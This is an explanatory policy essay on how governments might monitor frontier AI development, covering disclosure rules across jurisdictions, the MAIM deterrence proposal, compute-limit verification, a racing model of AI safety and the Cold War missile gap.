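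Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, thinks the industry can regulate itself effectively, but that safety, security and public trust also require it to work with the government, as he writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Washington has the people for this, but the task force has no right to see the models, so it will depend on how much the companies cooperate.

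### What companies must disclose about unreleased models

The US government used to require more of AI companies. A 2023 executive order by President Biden made them report when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State, European and Chinese rules now go further than federal ones, but they cover models used only inside companies unevenly.

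| Jurisdiction | Main duty of a frontier developer | Does it cover models used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | No general duty; early access is voluntary | Only if the developer agrees |
| California | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes: regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use |
| European Union | Notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches, or is certain to reach, 10²⁵ operations | Mostly not, if the use is purely internal |
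| China | Register and assess AI services before offering them to the public | No: the rules exempt research not offered to the public |

California's law, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, usually every three months. Anthropic's two-month head start with Mythos Preview could have begun and ended between two summaries. The office also has no responsibility for watching foreign powers.

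The White House accord of 29 September adds promises but no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Mascellino explains that, under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee this work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to Stan.

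The accord could improve safety if companies take it seriously, but it does little to help governments follow the race, because the auditors report to each company's board. A more useful minimum would be a confidential notice to CAISI or the NSA whenever a company begins using a model that is clearly better than any on sale. This would take the company little effort. Since a few more people would then know about the model, the notice should leave out the methods and stay on a secure network.

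### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that governments could use what they observe to stop one another from trying to dominate. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side dared launch nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate.

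The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it might dominate every other state if it kept control, and would endanger everyone if it lost control, so rivals would want to stop the project either way. They could start by secretly corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expected this response, none would try to gain sole control of superintelligence.

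Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. To keep it stable, they argue, states should tell one another how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency into them, so that a rival does not attack an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

Sabotage may be harder than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Developers save copies of a model's weights throughout training, so a crash usually costs them only the work since the last copy. To cause a long delay, an attacker would have to corrupt the model without anyone noticing or destroy a large number of chips. Even if a data centre were bombed, copies of the weights stored elsewhere would survive. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against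 an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This shows that states consider preventive strikes, but also that the threat of one is not very reliable.

In AI Frontiers, Arnold accepts much of the logic of MAIM but doubts that either side could observe the other well enough. A state could miss a real bid for dominance and act too late (a false negative), or attack a harmless project and possibly start a war (a false positive). A breakthrough might also come too quickly for anyone to confirm it, and the work may be spread across many companies and sites. A state that fears an attack on its own project may then strike first.

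False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, because real bids for dominance would be rare. If a fraction b of a rival's large AI projects are such bids, analysts detect a real bid with probability d, and they wrongly raise the alarm over a harmless project with probability f, then the chance that an alarm is real is:

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

If one AI project in 50 is a real attempt to build human-level AI, and analysts flag 90% of the real attempts but also 10% of the harmless projects, only about 16% of the flagged projects will be real attempts. A government could reasonably investigate a project on that basis, but not bomb it.

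Governments also have no agreed way to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business. OpenAI and Anthropic say openly that they are trying to build extremely powerful AI, and China could already call that a bid for dominance. MAIM probably works best as a warning to leaders that a crash programme could provoke an attack. Using it to decide when to attack would require better intelligence than agencies have shown they can provide.

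### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement to limit AI faces many of the same problems, though inspectors could ask for evidence that spies would have to steal. Each side would need to know where the other's advanced chips were, whether any of them were training a model above an agreed limit, and whether the other side had any secret sites. If the agreement also covered how companies used their models, inspectors would have to check inference, because a developer can use agents to do AI research without a large training run.

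Chips are the natural place to start because only a few factories make the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to uranium, whose scarcity helped governments control nuclear weapons. They suggest tracking sales and adding software to chips that reports their location. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips also occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they are training. The developer would later have to show inspectors a training history that matched the fingerprints, and the inspectors could rerun parts of it to check. They would need secure equipment, or the inspections would become another way to steal methods.

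Larger forbidden training runs are easier to find. At the chip speed assumed earlier for DeepSeek-R1, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 112 million chip-hours. Finishing it in six months would require roughly 26,000 chips drawing 28 megawatts. Inspectors might find a site of that size, but they could not rely on sales records alone, because the central estimate of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 25 times the number needed for the run.

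Better algorithms would make cheating easier every year. If efficiency improves tenfold in a year, the same capability would need only about 2,600 chips and 3 megawatts. To keep it out of reach, the parties would have to cut the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, and again to 10²⁴ the year after. They could try to limit research into algorithms instead, but a new idea can fit on a few pages, and satellites can't detect it. A limit on computing might therefore work for a few years, long enough to be useful in an emergency, but not permanently.

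Politics is a more immediate obstacle. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the president had rejected working together despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. China has publicly shown more enthusiasm for international rules and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025, but its proposals give no sign that it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The two countries did agree in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no way to verify compliance.

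### A race in which knowing more is dangerous

Better monitoring sounds like something everyone should want. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a mathematical reason for caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of:

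c − s

The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team prefers to win safely, but it may cut precautions if it dislikes the idea of a rival winning. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call this dislike enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it does not mind who wins.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. A team that knows its own capability but not its rival's does best to set s at half its capability. More safety would make it too likely to lose, and less would make a victory too dangerous. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75, and one with 1.2 chooses 0.6. The first team wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25% chance of disaster.

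When the teams can see each other's capabilities, the weaker team knows that it will lose if both are careful. Because it considers losing as bad as a disaster, it has no reason to take precautions, and without them it scores 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger team must cut its safety to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%. In general, the leader can stay ahead only if it keeps its safety within its lead in capability, up to the maximum of 1.

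| Capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 (close race) | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 (large lead) | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

When one team has a large lead, the same knowledge makes the race safe, because the leader can see that it does not need to cut corners. On average, though, the knowledge still increases the danger in this example. The teams would be safest if they knew nothing, even about themselves. Both would then choose complete safety, because a small cut in precautions would be too unlikely to change who won to justify the added risk.

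Learning a rival's capability can reduce the risk when the teams are less hostile, although Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that information increases it. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, their equations give an average risk of 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows its rival's. A trailing team that would find its rival's victory tolerable has less reason to take risks, and the leader can be more careful.

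The model simplifies the real race, in which there may be no single winner, nobody can choose an exact probability of disaster, and some safety work makes a product better. The model also gives the teams no way to make a deal. If both could prove that they had chosen complete safety, the more capable team would still win and nobody would face a disaster. The weaker team would be tempted to cheat, so each would have to verify the other's precautions. Governments currently put much more effort into measuring rivals' capabilities, but in the model, knowing only a rival's capabilities is riskier than knowing only its precautions.

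### The missile gap and when watching helps

During the Cold War, too little information fed an arms race. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the United States could not prove him wrong. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

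Pictures from the new Corona satellites soon disproved it. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, and it probably had just four in operation. The United States already had several times as many. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

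Better information did not stop the race, though. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, most of them after the gap had disappeared. In October 1961, the United States also announced in a speech how far behind the Soviet Union was. Some historians think the humiliation of having this weakness exposed helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

The missile gap is consistent with the race model. The United States had a large lead and did not know it, and the model predicts that information makes the leader safer in that case. The joint test of Kimi K3 was a smaller example, since it showed that the American lead in hacking was still substantial. Watching is more dangerous when it reveals a close race between hostile rivals, especially if they have no agreement to fall back on. That may describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google better than the United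 States and China, since the American companies are probably closer to one another than any of them is to Moonshot.

Who gets the information also matters, because in the model the danger comes from what the racing teams know. If only a government agency could see several American companies' unreleased AI models, it could judge whether all the companies needed to slow down without showing any of them how close its competitors were. Publishing every score would give the companies that information. For the same reason, a government that found its rival further behind than expected might do better to relax quietly than to announce it.
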